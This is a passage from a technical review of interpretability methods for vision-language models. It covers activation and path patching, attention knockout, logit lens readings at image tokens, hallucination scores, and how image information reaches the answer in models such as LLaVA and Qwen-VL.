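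Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, where each layer's output is added to what it received. Written with separate copies of the input *x*, its output is

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

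Replacing only *x₃* with another input tests whether *f₁* uses what *f₀* wrote, without changing *f₀*'s direct contribution. To test a complete explanation, researchers list the paths thought to matter, feed the other input to all the rest, and measure how much the output changes. In the table's example, one explanation might be that only paths through B matter. Corrupting A's direct path in the clean run lowers the difference by 0.5, from 3 to 2.5. Changing the whole input lowers it by 4, so the explanation accounts for 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%, of the effect.

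Real explanations can do much worse on this test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to a standard account of how a two-layer model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The account has three parts, which explained between 49% and 64% of the effect when tested separately, but only 28% together. Adding more paths through the first layer raised the combined figure to 49%, so a circuit can contain the right heads but leave out many of the routes between them.

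### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks a transfer of information instead of replacing a state. The researcher forbids chosen positions from attending to chosen others, for instance the answer position from attending to image tokens in layers 10 to 15. In practice, this means masking those positions in the same way as the causal mask hides later ones. If the logit difference falls, the model was using that connection. The method needs no second photograph or question, and it directly tests which positions exchange information. (Wang and colleagues use "knockout" differently, for replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs.)

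Blocking a connection removes information, but it also strengthens the remaining connections, because the attention weights must still sum to one. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the image and 0.4 on the text, blocking its connection to the image raises the text's weight to 1. The head then copies the text 2.5 times as strongly as before, which may itself change the answer.

A weak effect is also hard to interpret. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that information may already have passed between the two positions in earlier layers. Image information may also reach the answer position through the question tokens, and a knockout can make the model rely on this route more than it normally does. A knockout is therefore better at showing that a connection matters than at ruling one out.

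### Choosing what to corrupt

A patch can only detect states that differ between the two inputs. If both runs contain a yes-or-no question, components that recognise this kind of question have the same output in each, and patching them does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "is the leader of". This locates components that handle the particular politician but misses those that handle political leaders in general. The choice of corruption therefore decides what the experiment is about. A presence question offers three main options:

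| Corruption | What differs between the runs | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image tokens | Almost everything that the image conveys | States that depend on a usable image |
| A photograph without the object | The object, and whatever else changed in the picture | States that carry evidence of the object or depend on it |
| A different object word in the question | The object asked about | States that carry the word or depend on it |

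The last option has a built-in check. When the image comes first, the image tokens are the same for "dog" and "cat", so patching them must have exactly zero effect. Any other result points to a mistake in the code. Effects can begin only at the object word. With a changed photograph, they can begin at the image tokens, but many of these tokens will differ even where the scene looks the same, because the encoder lets image patches exchange information.

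Noise is the easiest corruption to produce because it needs no second picture. The usual method for text adds random values to the embeddings of the important words, with a spread three times that of the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this noise with replacing the words with similar ones of the same length. When GPT-2 XL completed factual sentences, noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. Word replacement gave a peak two to five times weaker, depending on how many layers they patched together.

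Their explanation is that noise creates states the model never encountered in training, which disrupts components unrelated to the missing information. For example, the heads that copy "Mary" give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on clean sentences. After a word replacement, they attend to the other name in the same way, but after noise they divide their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that steer them recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half after noise (0.49).

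Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and word replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. They still recommend word replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model may still find the right answer if the noise is slightly below the usual amount. These findings all come from text-only language models with at most 6 billion parameters.

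In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to VLMs. They replaced noise with semantic image pairs, two pictures that differ in one known respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older VLM with cross-attention, and corrupted either the picture or the text, never both. Patching the MLPs highlighted early and middle layers in both models when they used image pairs, but only the last layer when they used noise.

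Golovanevsky and colleagues give several reasons to trust the image pairs more. The results resemble those from replacing words in the question, and in BLIP they also match the results from pictures edited by an image generator, for example to put a man on a chair instead of on sand. This agreement is a good sign because the methods could have disagreed. They also point out that earlier studies of language models found middle layers to be important. This is weaker support, because one of the main studies they cite also used noise, and its middle-layer peak shrank when Zhang and Nanda switched to word replacement.

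Image pairs also control for fewer differences than word replacement does. Two real photographs of animals on grass differ in lighting, pose and background, and a patch may carry over any of these differences. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that image encoders recognise objects reliably in different settings, but the background still changes the vectors. Editing a single photograph removes most of these differences, though the image generator may leave artefacts. For a question about whether a dog is present, painting the dog out of the picture comes closest to changing only the evidence for the dog.

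The two inputs in a pair must produce different answers, whatever the corruption. Yang and colleagues drop all pairs that do not, because their measure is then always zero. They would drop a pair that swaps "dog" for "cat" when the photograph shows both animals, since the answer stays "Yes". They also keep both inputs the same length in tokens.

Trying more than one corruption can reveal components that a single corruption misses. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of "John", patching usually missed most of the three heads that copy "Mary". When they changed the first mention of each name, almost every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small, specific changes when searching for components and a wide variety of changes when testing a finished explanation.

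### Separating the object from the verdict

Golovanevsky and colleagues asked questions such as "puppy or goat?", so the correct answer was also the name of the object. A patch that restores "puppy" may therefore have restored the model's representation of the object or its choice of answer. Yes-or-no questions can separate the two, but a single pair of inputs is not enough, because changing the photograph from a dog to a cat while still asking "Is there a dog?" changes both the animal and the answer.

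The solution is to cross two photographs with two questions. The following example is constructed, with no measurements from a real model. The numbers are "Yes" minus "No":

| | "Is there a dog?" | "Is there a cat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | +3 | −1 |
| Photograph of a cat | −1 | +3 |

Let *p* be +1 for the dog photograph and −1 for the cat photograph, and let *q* be +1 and −1 for the two questions in the same way. The four cells then follow the formula

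$$\Delta = 1 + 2pq$$

The constant 1 is a bias towards "Yes", and the product *pq* is the verdict, which is +1 when the question matches the photograph. Now take the run with a dog photograph and a dog question, and replace one of its states with the corresponding state from each of the other three runs. Suppose the state encodes only the animal in the photograph (*p*), only the animal in the question (*q*), or only the verdict (*pq*). The patched run gives:

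| The state comes from | It encodes the photographed animal | It encodes the animal asked about | It encodes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph, dog question ("No") | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Dog photograph, cat question ("No") | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Cat photograph, cat question ("Yes") | −1 | −1 | +3 |

The first row is the usual experiment, which changes the photograph. It cannot show whether a state encodes the photographed animal or the verdict. The last row can, because both animals change while the correct answer remains "Yes". Patching in a state that encodes one of the animals creates a mismatch and turns the answer to "No", whereas patching in a state that encodes the verdict leaves the answer at "Yes". Image tokens must follow the first column because they cannot depend on the question.

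Wang and colleagues' work on names is a precedent. The heads that steer attention away from "John" could be passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues built six sets of sentences that combined different versions of these two signals, and patched in the heads' outputs from each set. The logit differences were close to a weighted sum, 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when original and −1 when inverted. A sum like this cannot give the right answers to a presence question, so a researcher has to look for the product of its two signals, which requires all four cells.

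This design cannot distinguish a state that holds the verdict from one that encodes both animals but has not yet compared them. When the second kind of state comes from the run with a cat photograph and a cat question, it brings in a matching pair, so the answer stays at "Yes", just as it would if the state held the verdict. Patching smaller pieces may separate the two cases. If replacing a single head's output within the state reproduces one of the first two columns, the animals are still separately available there. Failure to find such a piece would be weaker evidence that they are not, because the separation might follow directions in the vector that no single head controls.

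A researcher can use the reworded question "Is the dog missing from the image?" to test whether a state that behaves like the verdict encodes a finding about the picture or only the reply. Suppose the model correctly answers "No" to this question about the dog photograph. The researcher replaces a state at the answer position with the corresponding state from a run on the same photograph with the question "Is there a cat?", where the answer is also "No". The patched model should switch to "Yes" if the state encodes the finding that the object is absent, but its answer won't change if the state encodes only the reply.

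## Object names readable at the image positions

Patches exchange information inside the image encoder, so the evidence for a dog may not be in the image tokens that cover the dog. To locate it, researchers can delete tokens and check whether the model still recognises the dog, or read each token with the logit lens.

### Removing the tokens that cover an object

Neo, Ong and colleagues tried both in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They deleted a token by replacing it with the average vector of the image tokens from 50,000 photographs. The model then described the picture or answered a question, either "Is there a [object] in this image?" or an open one such as "What is on the bed?" They counted how many originally correct answers became wrong.

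The experiments with descriptions and yes-or-no questions used COCO photographs with few objects and a single small target. They included only pictures in which the model recognised the target normally but missed it once noise covered it. This excludes cases where the model guesses an object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from the laptop beside it, so the effects would probably be smaller on unselected pictures.

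These yes-or-no results are the share of correct "Yes" answers that turned into "No". LLaVA-Phi is a related model that uses a different language model.

| Tokens removed | Number | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object | 12.6 on average | 15.4% | 28.5% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 on average | 51.3% | 86.5% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 on average | 64.1% | 95.5% |
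| Highest gradient for "Yes" | 40 | 35.9% | 26.6% |
| Highest gradient for "Yes" | 60 | 48.7% | 41.0% |
| Random | 60 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Random | 250 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 on average | 0% | 0% |

Removing about 33 tokens in and around the object does far more damage than removing 250 at random. The gradient rows are a stronger control, because the tokens removed there are the ones an attribution method rates most important for the "Yes". Register tokens are background patches with unusually long vectors, which earlier work suggested might hold a summary of the whole picture. Removing them changed no answers, so the model does not seem to depend on such a summary for small objects.

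Without the tokens directly over the object, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "Yes" about 85% of the time. That rate dropped sharply only when the neighbouring tokens were removed too. The encoder may have copied evidence of the object into those neighbours, or the object's edges may extend into them.

In LLaVA-1.5, the yes-or-no answers were also more robust than the others. Removing the object's tokens and those adjacent to them disrupted 72% of the descriptions and 87% of the open answers, but only 51% of the "Yes" answers. A presence question supplies the object's name, so weak remaining evidence or a bias towards "Yes" may be enough to produce a "Yes" answer. LLaVA-Phi does not show the same pattern (83%, 96% and 86%).

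The LLaVA-1.5 figures come from the 2024 preprint and seem to rest on only about 39 photographs, although 4,318 passed the filters, because every yes-or-no percentage for this model is a multiple of 1/39. If so, the advantage over 40 high-gradient tokens is 20 photographs against 14, which could be chance. LLaVA-Phi's percentages fit a sample of about 488, and the gap there is 86% to 27%, so the claim that the evidence is local depends mainly on that model. The random control is also fairly easy to beat. Random tokens are scattered, so the neighbours of each removed token usually remain and show much the same thing. Removing a compact block elsewhere in the picture would be a fairer comparison.

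### Object words by layer

Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every image token of LLaVA-1.5 and took the top word. In late layers the words often described what the patch showed, sometimes in detail, although nothing in LLaVA's training requires this. Patches on a patterned sweater gave "pattern", "cross" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". In another picture, patches gave the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month".

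Some readable words had little to do with the answer. In a picture of apples, the logit lens returned numbers at background patches that looked like a count of the fruit. Deleting the tokens at those patches hardly changed the model's description, and numbers still appeared at some of the positions afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect that the numbers are a by-product of the language model's processing.

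These are examples from single pictures, with no count of how many tokens become readable at each layer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, give approximate layer boundaries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. In layers 5 to 18, the top words have little to do with the patches. In layers 19 to 26 they match, and in the last five layers they tend to be punctuation and conjunctions. Jiang and colleagues chose the boundaries partly by inspecting examples and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective. *When Language Overwrites Vision* also reports punctuation in the last layers.

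Object words are therefore easiest to read in about eight layers, but the information is present much earlier. Deletions at the input to the language model, where the lens finds nothing meaningful, still destroyed recognition. The lens shows "dog" only once the vector lines up with the output vocabulary, which may be long after the model could have used the information. Krojer and colleagues could interpret far more image tokens without the output vocabulary, which also suggests this.

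### How closely the readings follow the object's outline

The probabilities of a single word, such as "cat", at every patch form a map of the picture. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, measured how well such maps fit the object. They used the RefCOCO collections, in which each phrase refers to one object in a COCO photograph and annotators have outlined that object. To score a map, they kept the patches with above-average probability and divided the area where these patches overlap the outline by the total area that the patches and the outline cover together.

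They also trained models to produce better maps. Their Logit Lens Loss rewards a high probability for the object's word *v* at patches inside its bounding box (the set *P*) and a low one at all other patches (*Q*):

$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} \log p(v \mid h_L(s)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{s \in Q} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_L(s))\big)$$

Here *h_L(s)* is the vector at patch *s* after the last layer. Half of this loss is added to the usual next-word loss. The ranges below cover the three RefCOCO collections:

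| Model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7–59.4% | 52.4–63.2% |
| Fine-tuned with the usual loss only | 50.3–61.2% | 53.7–65.1% |
| Fine-tuned with Logit Lens Loss added | 58.6–67.8% | 63.1–71.2% |

The original maps follow the objects clearly but not precisely. Fine-tuning with the usual loss hardly helped, so the improvement came from supervising the patches directly. The added loss also roughly tripled the contrast, measured as the object's average score inside its box relative to the whole picture, while the usual loss did not improve it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki say that the maps often work poorly in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, though in their table the original Qwen scores higher than the original LLaVA.

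The overlap figures probably understate how well the lens finds an object. A phrase like "woman in a blue shirt" excludes the other women in the picture, but a map for "woman" should include them all. The patches are also too coarse to trace an outline. When a separate segmentation model redrew the outlines from boxes around the mapped regions, LLaVA's scores rose by about another 8 points. Deciding whether an object is present doesn't require singling out one instance or tracing its outline.

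Adding the loss also improved answers on the popular split of POPE. LLaVA's accuracy was 86.2% originally, 90.0% after the usual fine-tuning and 92.4% after fine-tuning with the added loss. Qwen's was 86.8%, 90.5% and 93.9%. But the fine-tuning data included about 160,000 questions of the same type on COCO photographs, which probably explains most of the gain from the usual fine-tuning. When Qwen was trained on RefCOCO phrases and general instructions instead, it reached 87.9% with the loss and 86.3% without it. With the loss, it answered only about 34 more of the 3,000 questions correctly than the original model did.

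The sharper maps cannot themselves explain why the model answers better, because they come from the image vectors after the last layer, which the model does not use to produce its answer. Attention in the last layer uses vectors from the layer before, and the answer depends only on the final vector at the answer position. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out that the usual loss therefore has a gradient of exactly zero at the final image vectors. The added loss can only have helped by changing weights that affect earlier layers. A word that the lens finds at an image token after the last layer likewise cannot itself influence the answer.

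### Readings when the question comes first

Abhinandan and colleagues tested how the order of image and question affects the lens readings in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a photograph of a living room with a sleeping cat and a football match on television, and asked "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" With the image first, the lens probabilities were identical for the two questions, and the cosine similarity between the two sets of image vectors was 1.000 at every layer. With the question first, the similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer, and the lens probabilities also changed.

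Words related to each object were readable at the image patches covering it. At layer 28, patches on the television gave "soccer" and "stadium", and patches on the cat gave "asleep" and "striped". The probability of cat words was 8.6 times as concentrated inside the cat's bounding box as outside it.

Asking about the cat changed the vectors across the whole picture, not mainly at the patches that show the cat. The two questions shifted the vectors in almost the same direction, and only about 5% of each shift was specific to the question. The lens probabilities on the two objects differed between the questions, but Abhinandan and colleagues warn that the direction of this difference is unstable on a single image.

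A measurement over many photographs by Abhinandan and colleagues supports the basic result. They compared image vectors at layer 18 when the prompt included a question with those from the image alone. The average similarity was 0.86 when the question came before the image and 0.91 when it came after it. The second figure is below 1 only because a system message came before the image.

Putting the question before the image lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on POPE from 89.1% to 87.0%. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 50.0% because it answered "Yes" to every question. In one example, asking first whether an adult was chasing a child changed the readings at some patches from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase", and the model answered wrongly. Abhinandan and colleagues interpret such readings as better perception that the model then fails to use. But the image tokens could also have copied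 words or associations from the question. If "Is there a dog in the image?" comes first, "dog" at a patch may come from the question rather than the photograph, so lens readings are better evidence that an object is present when the image comes first.

### The highest reading as a presence score

Nick Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2025) used the lens to detect hallucinations in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. Their score for an object word *o*, often called internal confidence, is its highest lens probability at any image token *i* and layer *ℓ*:

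$$c(o) = \max_{i,\,\ell}\; p(o \mid h_\ell(i))$$

When the image comes first in the prompt, this score is fixed before the model generates any text. If the model names an absent object whose score is low, the error probably arose later, at the text positions. A high score for an absent object would suggest that the image tokens themselves are misleading, but a single stray reading among the thousands is enough to raise the score.

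Jiang and colleagues compared internal confidence with their own attention-based score. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO photographs in detail and used the annotations to sort the object words into 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated ones. The usual measure here is AUROC, the probability that a random real object scores higher than a random hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50%. Their attention score reached about 74%, which they report as 8.82% higher than internal confidence. That puts internal confidence at about 65% if they mean percentage points, or about 68% if they mean a relative gain. On another model, Shikra, the two scores performed about equally well.

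*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost equal F1 values on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.681 for internal confidence and 0.684 for the attention score. Both comparisons come from teams proposing a rival method, but both show that the highest reading separates real objects from hallucinated ones only moderately well. COCO's missing labels also make every such score look somewhat worse than it is.

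Wang and colleagues raised F1 to 0.79 by checking only the three image tokens that received the most attention when the model wrote the object word. They read each token with the lens and looked for a word of similar meaning. A reading of "dog" seems to be better evidence when it comes from a patch that the model is attending to. But some of the gain may come from looser matching, since this method accepts "vehicle" for "car" while internal confidence uses only the exact word.

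### Whether hallucinated objects draw less attention

The two attention studies appear to contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues report that the model attends less to the image when it writes a hallucinated object word. Wang and colleagues find no systematic difference and conclude that a lack of visual attention does not cause the hallucinations. Both used LLaVA-1.5-7B and captions of COCO photographs, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict.

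The two studies measured different layers, which explains much of their disagreement. Jiang and colleagues averaged the share of attention on the image over heads and summed it over layers 5 to 18. The total was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or about 12% and 9% of the attention per layer on average. They found a gap in the same direction in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues looked at layers 20 to 27, where LLaVA's attention to the image peaks. They number layers from 1, so these are layers 19 to 26 in Jiang and colleagues' numbering, the same eight layers in which object words become readable. Hallucinated objects could easily draw less attention than real ones in the earlier range and equal attention in the later one.

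The studies also describe the earlier range differently. Jiang and colleagues say attention to the image is high there, while Wang and colleagues say attention to text dominates. Both descriptions are compatible with an average of 12% if some heads attend to the image much more than others.

An average can also hide differences between heads. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell real from hallucinated objects using each head's share of attention on the image. In a separate experiment, they strengthened attention to the image in one range of layers at a time and counted the captions that named at least one absent object:

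| Layers, numbered from 0 | Classifier accuracy | Classifier AUROC | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 82.6% | 89.6% | 31.0% |
| 5–18 | 84.5% | 90.2% | 25.0% |
| 19–26 | 81.5% | 87.3% | 53.4% |
| 27–31 | 77.7% | 84.3% | 53.4% |
| No change to attention | – | – | 53.0% |

Answering "real" every time would be right for about 70% of the words, so the classifier learned something from layers 19 to 26, where Wang and colleagues found equal averages. The amount of attention may be the same while its distribution over heads differs.

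But the classifier may have learned something other than hallucination. It did almost as well with just the first five layers, long before object words become readable. It could be using a word's position in the caption. As a caption grows, attention is divided between the image and more text, so if hallucinated objects tend to come late, they will draw less visual attention simply because of their position. The comparison of 1.70 with 1.25 has the same weakness, because it pools words from all parts of the captions. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at matching positions would show whether position explains these results.

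The second experiment is better evidence that the earlier layers matter, because it changes the attention and measures the result. Strengthening attention in layers 5 to 18 halved the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image, but strengthening it in layers 19 to 26 had no such effect. This fits the view of Wang and colleagues that the amount of attention in the later layers is not the problem. However, the intervention also changes how attention is distributed, because it adds most weight to patches that several heads already attend to strongly. The results are also sensitive to the strength of the intervention. A slightly stronger setting reduced the share to 1%, but F1 fell from 76.1 to 49.3 as the captions became much less accurate and complete.

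If attention in the later layers is equal for correct and hallucinated objects, the difference must lie in what the model attends to. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the logit lens decoded the attended patches as "suit" or "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When the model hallucinated a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that the lens did not decode as a phone.

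Wang and colleagues also masked the attended regions of the photograph and had the model write the caption again. The hallucinated object disappeared in about two thirds of cases. They attribute these hallucinations to ambiguous regions, such as a round ceramic shape that the model identified as a bowl. In the other third, the object came back and attention moved elsewhere, which they attribute to expectations from context, such as expecting a microwave in a kitchen. The logit lens often decoded the objects that were really there at the attended patches, but the model still named the absent one. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because a new caption can differ from the first and omit the object for reasons unrelated to the mask.

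Both studies concern object words that the model wrote itself, so the results may not carry over to yes-or-no answers. In a caption, the model has to produce the name "microwave", and the studies measure attention as it does so. When a user asks "Is there a microwave in the image?", the question already contains the name, and the model might answer "Yes" out of bias without attending to any particular region. One could easily adapt the lens check by looking up "microwave" at the patches that the answer position attends to most. But many image tokens are unreadable with the logit lens, so many correct "Yes" answers would also fail the check.

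## The routes by which image information reaches the answer

Evidence in the image tokens can reach the answer position in two ways. On the direct pathway, attention heads at the answer position copy it from the image tokens. On the text-mediated pathway, heads at the question tokens copy it first, and heads at the answer position then copy it from there. Two teams used attention knockout to find out which pathway LLaVA uses and reached opposite conclusions.

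### Hiding the object from the answer position

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5's answer position from attending to chosen image tokens. They reused the open questions from their deletion experiment, 100 in all, and began the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. The figures show performance relative to the unblocked model, where 1.00 means no loss:

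| Image tokens hidden from the answer position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All except the object and adjacent tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

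Neo and colleagues conclude that information about the object moves directly from its image tokens to the answer position in the middle to late layers, and that information about the surroundings arrives in earlier layers. They also tested a proposal that the model first gathers a summary in the last row of image tokens. When they blocked that row from attending to the other image tokens, no answers changed.

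The last column makes the main conclusion less secure. About two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct even when the answer position could not attend to the object or its neighbours in any layer. When Neo and colleagues deleted the same tokens at the input, only 13% of the answers to these open questions stayed correct. So for roughly half of the questions, the evidence started in those tokens but reached the answer by some other route. It could have passed through the question, the supplied words "It is", or other image tokens, because the experiment blocked none of these.

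### From the image to the question, and then to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked the question tokens as well. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and used about 5,500 questions of six types from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs. They analysed only the questions that the model answered correctly. Each knockout covered nine neighbouring layers, and they measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

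Hiding the image from the answer position had almost no effect, apart from a slight drop on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Hiding the question from the answer position lowered the probability for all six question types, mostly in the middle layers. The largest drop was about 30%, on questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"

The greatest damage came from hiding the image from the question tokens. In layers 0 to 4 this lowered the probability by about 60% on average. A second drop followed around layer 10, of about 21% for four of the types and less for the other two. Zhang and colleagues then divided the image into patches that showed the objects in the question and patches that did not. The patches without the objects accounted for most of the first drop, and the patches with them for most of the second. From these results they infer three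 stages:

1. In the lowest layers, the question tokens take in general information about the whole picture.
2. Around layer 10, they take in information about the objects that the question mentions.
3. In the middle layers, the answer position reads the combined result from the question tokens.

The order of the stages held for knockouts of 1 to 15 layers. Three other LLaVA models gave similar results, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, though its first drop was considerably smaller.

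The first stage is the hardest to interpret. Most patches don't show the objects, so hiding those patches in the lowest layers removes most of the picture and shifts a lot of attention onto the remaining tokens. Some of the 60% fall in probability may come from this disruption rather than from the loss of general information about the scene. The fall also may not change the answer, since a correct word that starts at a probability of 0.9 would still have 0.36 and could remain the top choice.

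Another result supports early transfer without relying on blocked attention. Zhang and colleagues deleted all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B, and its accuracy did not fall. The information the model needed, or a sufficient copy of it, had evidently left the image tokens by halfway through the layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this timing. When all tokens after the image are blocked from attending to an object's tokens, LLaVA models locate the object much worse if the block covers early to middle layers, but hardly worse if it covers later ones. Neo and colleagues blocked only the answer position from attending to the object, and found that doing so in the early layers did no harm to performance. The tasks differ, but question tokens taking in information about the object early would explain both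 results.

### Yes-or-no questions about two objects

Only one of the six question types has yes-or-no answers. It contains 991 questions about whether objects are present, such as "Are there either women or men that are running?" Zhang and colleagues left out plain yes-or-no questions, like "Is there a dog?", because they considered them too simple.

The two-object questions followed the same stages in the same layers, but with a small second drop. Zhang and colleagues also hid parts of the question from the answer position. Hiding the object words had less effect than hiding the rest of the question, so the answer position seems to read the result mainly from words other than "women" or "men". Later words such as "running" can attend to both the image and the object words, so they may collect the information the model needs. In a POPE question, "in the image?" and the formatting instruction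 could do the same.

When a question offered two options, such as "wood or metal?", image information around layer 10 went mostly to the correct option. This might mean that a word in the question draws information from the image only if it matches something there, which would help the model decide whether an object is present. Alternatively, the model might compare both words with the image, with the comparison visible only at the correct one. The experiment may not distinguish these explanations, because it measured only the probability of the correct answer. If "metal" attends to the image but matches nothing there, its vector may change little, and blocking that attention would then have no effect.

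### Masking each route on POPE

Qian and colleagues tested both routes on plain presence questions in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the older Qwen-VL-Chat. They used two of the knockouts that *What's in the Image?* (2024) defines. One hides the image from the output tokens, and the other hides it from the question tokens. The table gives accuracy on the random, popular and adversarial splits of POPE. The last row is calculated from their reported drops, which for LLaVA were 32.2, 35.9 and 32.0 points.

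| Image hidden from | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 83.7 / 80.9 | 84.5 / 83.4 / 80.5 |
| Output tokens | 83.2 / 82.0 / 79.7 | 83.4 / 83.1 / 80.9 |
| Question tokens | 52.9 / 47.8 / 48.9 | 49.5 / 51.2 / 50.6 |

The first mask hardly hurt performance on presence questions, but it made captions less accurate. The share of LLaVA's captions that named an absent object rose from 52.2% to 62.4%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the first share rose from 43.4% to 78.4% and the second from 13.5% to 48.0%. Qian and colleagues conclude that the pathways the models use depend on the question's format, and that presence questions rely on the text-mediated pathway.

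With the second mask, both models' accuracy fell to about chance. The F1 scores imply that LLaVA answered "Yes" to about two thirds of the questions and Qwen-VL-Chat to about a quarter.

It is unclear from their description whether Qian and colleagues treated the answer position as an output token or a question token, and how much the two masks can show depends on this. If they treated it as an output token, the first mask blocks the direct pathway and the second blocks the text-mediated one. If they treated it as a question token, the first mask doesn't affect a one-word answer, and the second hides the image from that answer completely, so any model would have to guess.

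The small effects of the first mask don't settle it either. Qian and colleagues sampled the answers from the model's probabilities, so two runs would differ slightly even without a mask. Qwen-VL-Chat's changes of −1.1, −0.3 and +0.4 points could easily come from this sampling. LLaVA's accuracy fell on all three splits, which suggests that the mask did reach the answer position. This is only weak evidence, because the splits share the same "Yes" questions.

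### Swapping photographs instead of blocking attention

A knockout tests whether a model can work without a connection. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses activation patching to find out which connection the model normally uses. Its main model is Qwen3-VL-4B, and it repeats the central experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B.

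The experiments covered three tasks, which were recognising an object ("What is the person holding?"), describing the spatial relation between two objects ("Where is the cup in relation to the plate?") and locating one object in the picture ("Where is the dog in the image?"). Each task used both real photographs and simple drawings of coloured shapes. Every test paired two images that had different correct answers to the same question, and the model had to answer correctly for both.

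They took states from the run on the other image, called the counterfactual, and patched them into the run on the original image. Each patch covered all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the answer position. Their restoration score is the normalised effect of the patch, calculated with the probability of the counterfactual image's correct answer instead of a logit difference.

Patching the image tokens cannot separate the two pathways on its own. If the swap takes place at layer 10, both the question tokens and the answer position read the counterfactual image from then on. Patching the question tokens is more informative, particularly in all layers at once. The question tokens then carry information from one image while the image tokens hold the other, and the answer shows which of them the answer position follows. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

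| Task | Images | Pairs | Follows the question tokens | Follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Spatial relations | Drawings | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Location | Drawings | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Location | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

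Recognition thus uses the direct pathway, while spatial relations use the text-mediated one. Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. For spatial relations, the effect of patching the image tokens shrank in the middle layers as the effect of patching the question tokens grew, and in later layers patching the answer position had the largest effect. For recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same difference between tasks.

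The pathway for locating an object depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model may first have to find the one the question names, while a drawing of a single shape has nothing else to confuse it with. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, showed text mediation for both kinds of image.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt also changed the pathway for recognition. The standard prompt ended with "Answer with a single word." When it instead ended with a list such as "circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question tokens in the middle layers often switched the answer. The model was about equally accurate with both prompts, so the change was not just a result of the task becoming easier or harder. Rephrasing the question without a list left the pathway unchanged, as did listing the answers for the other two tasks.

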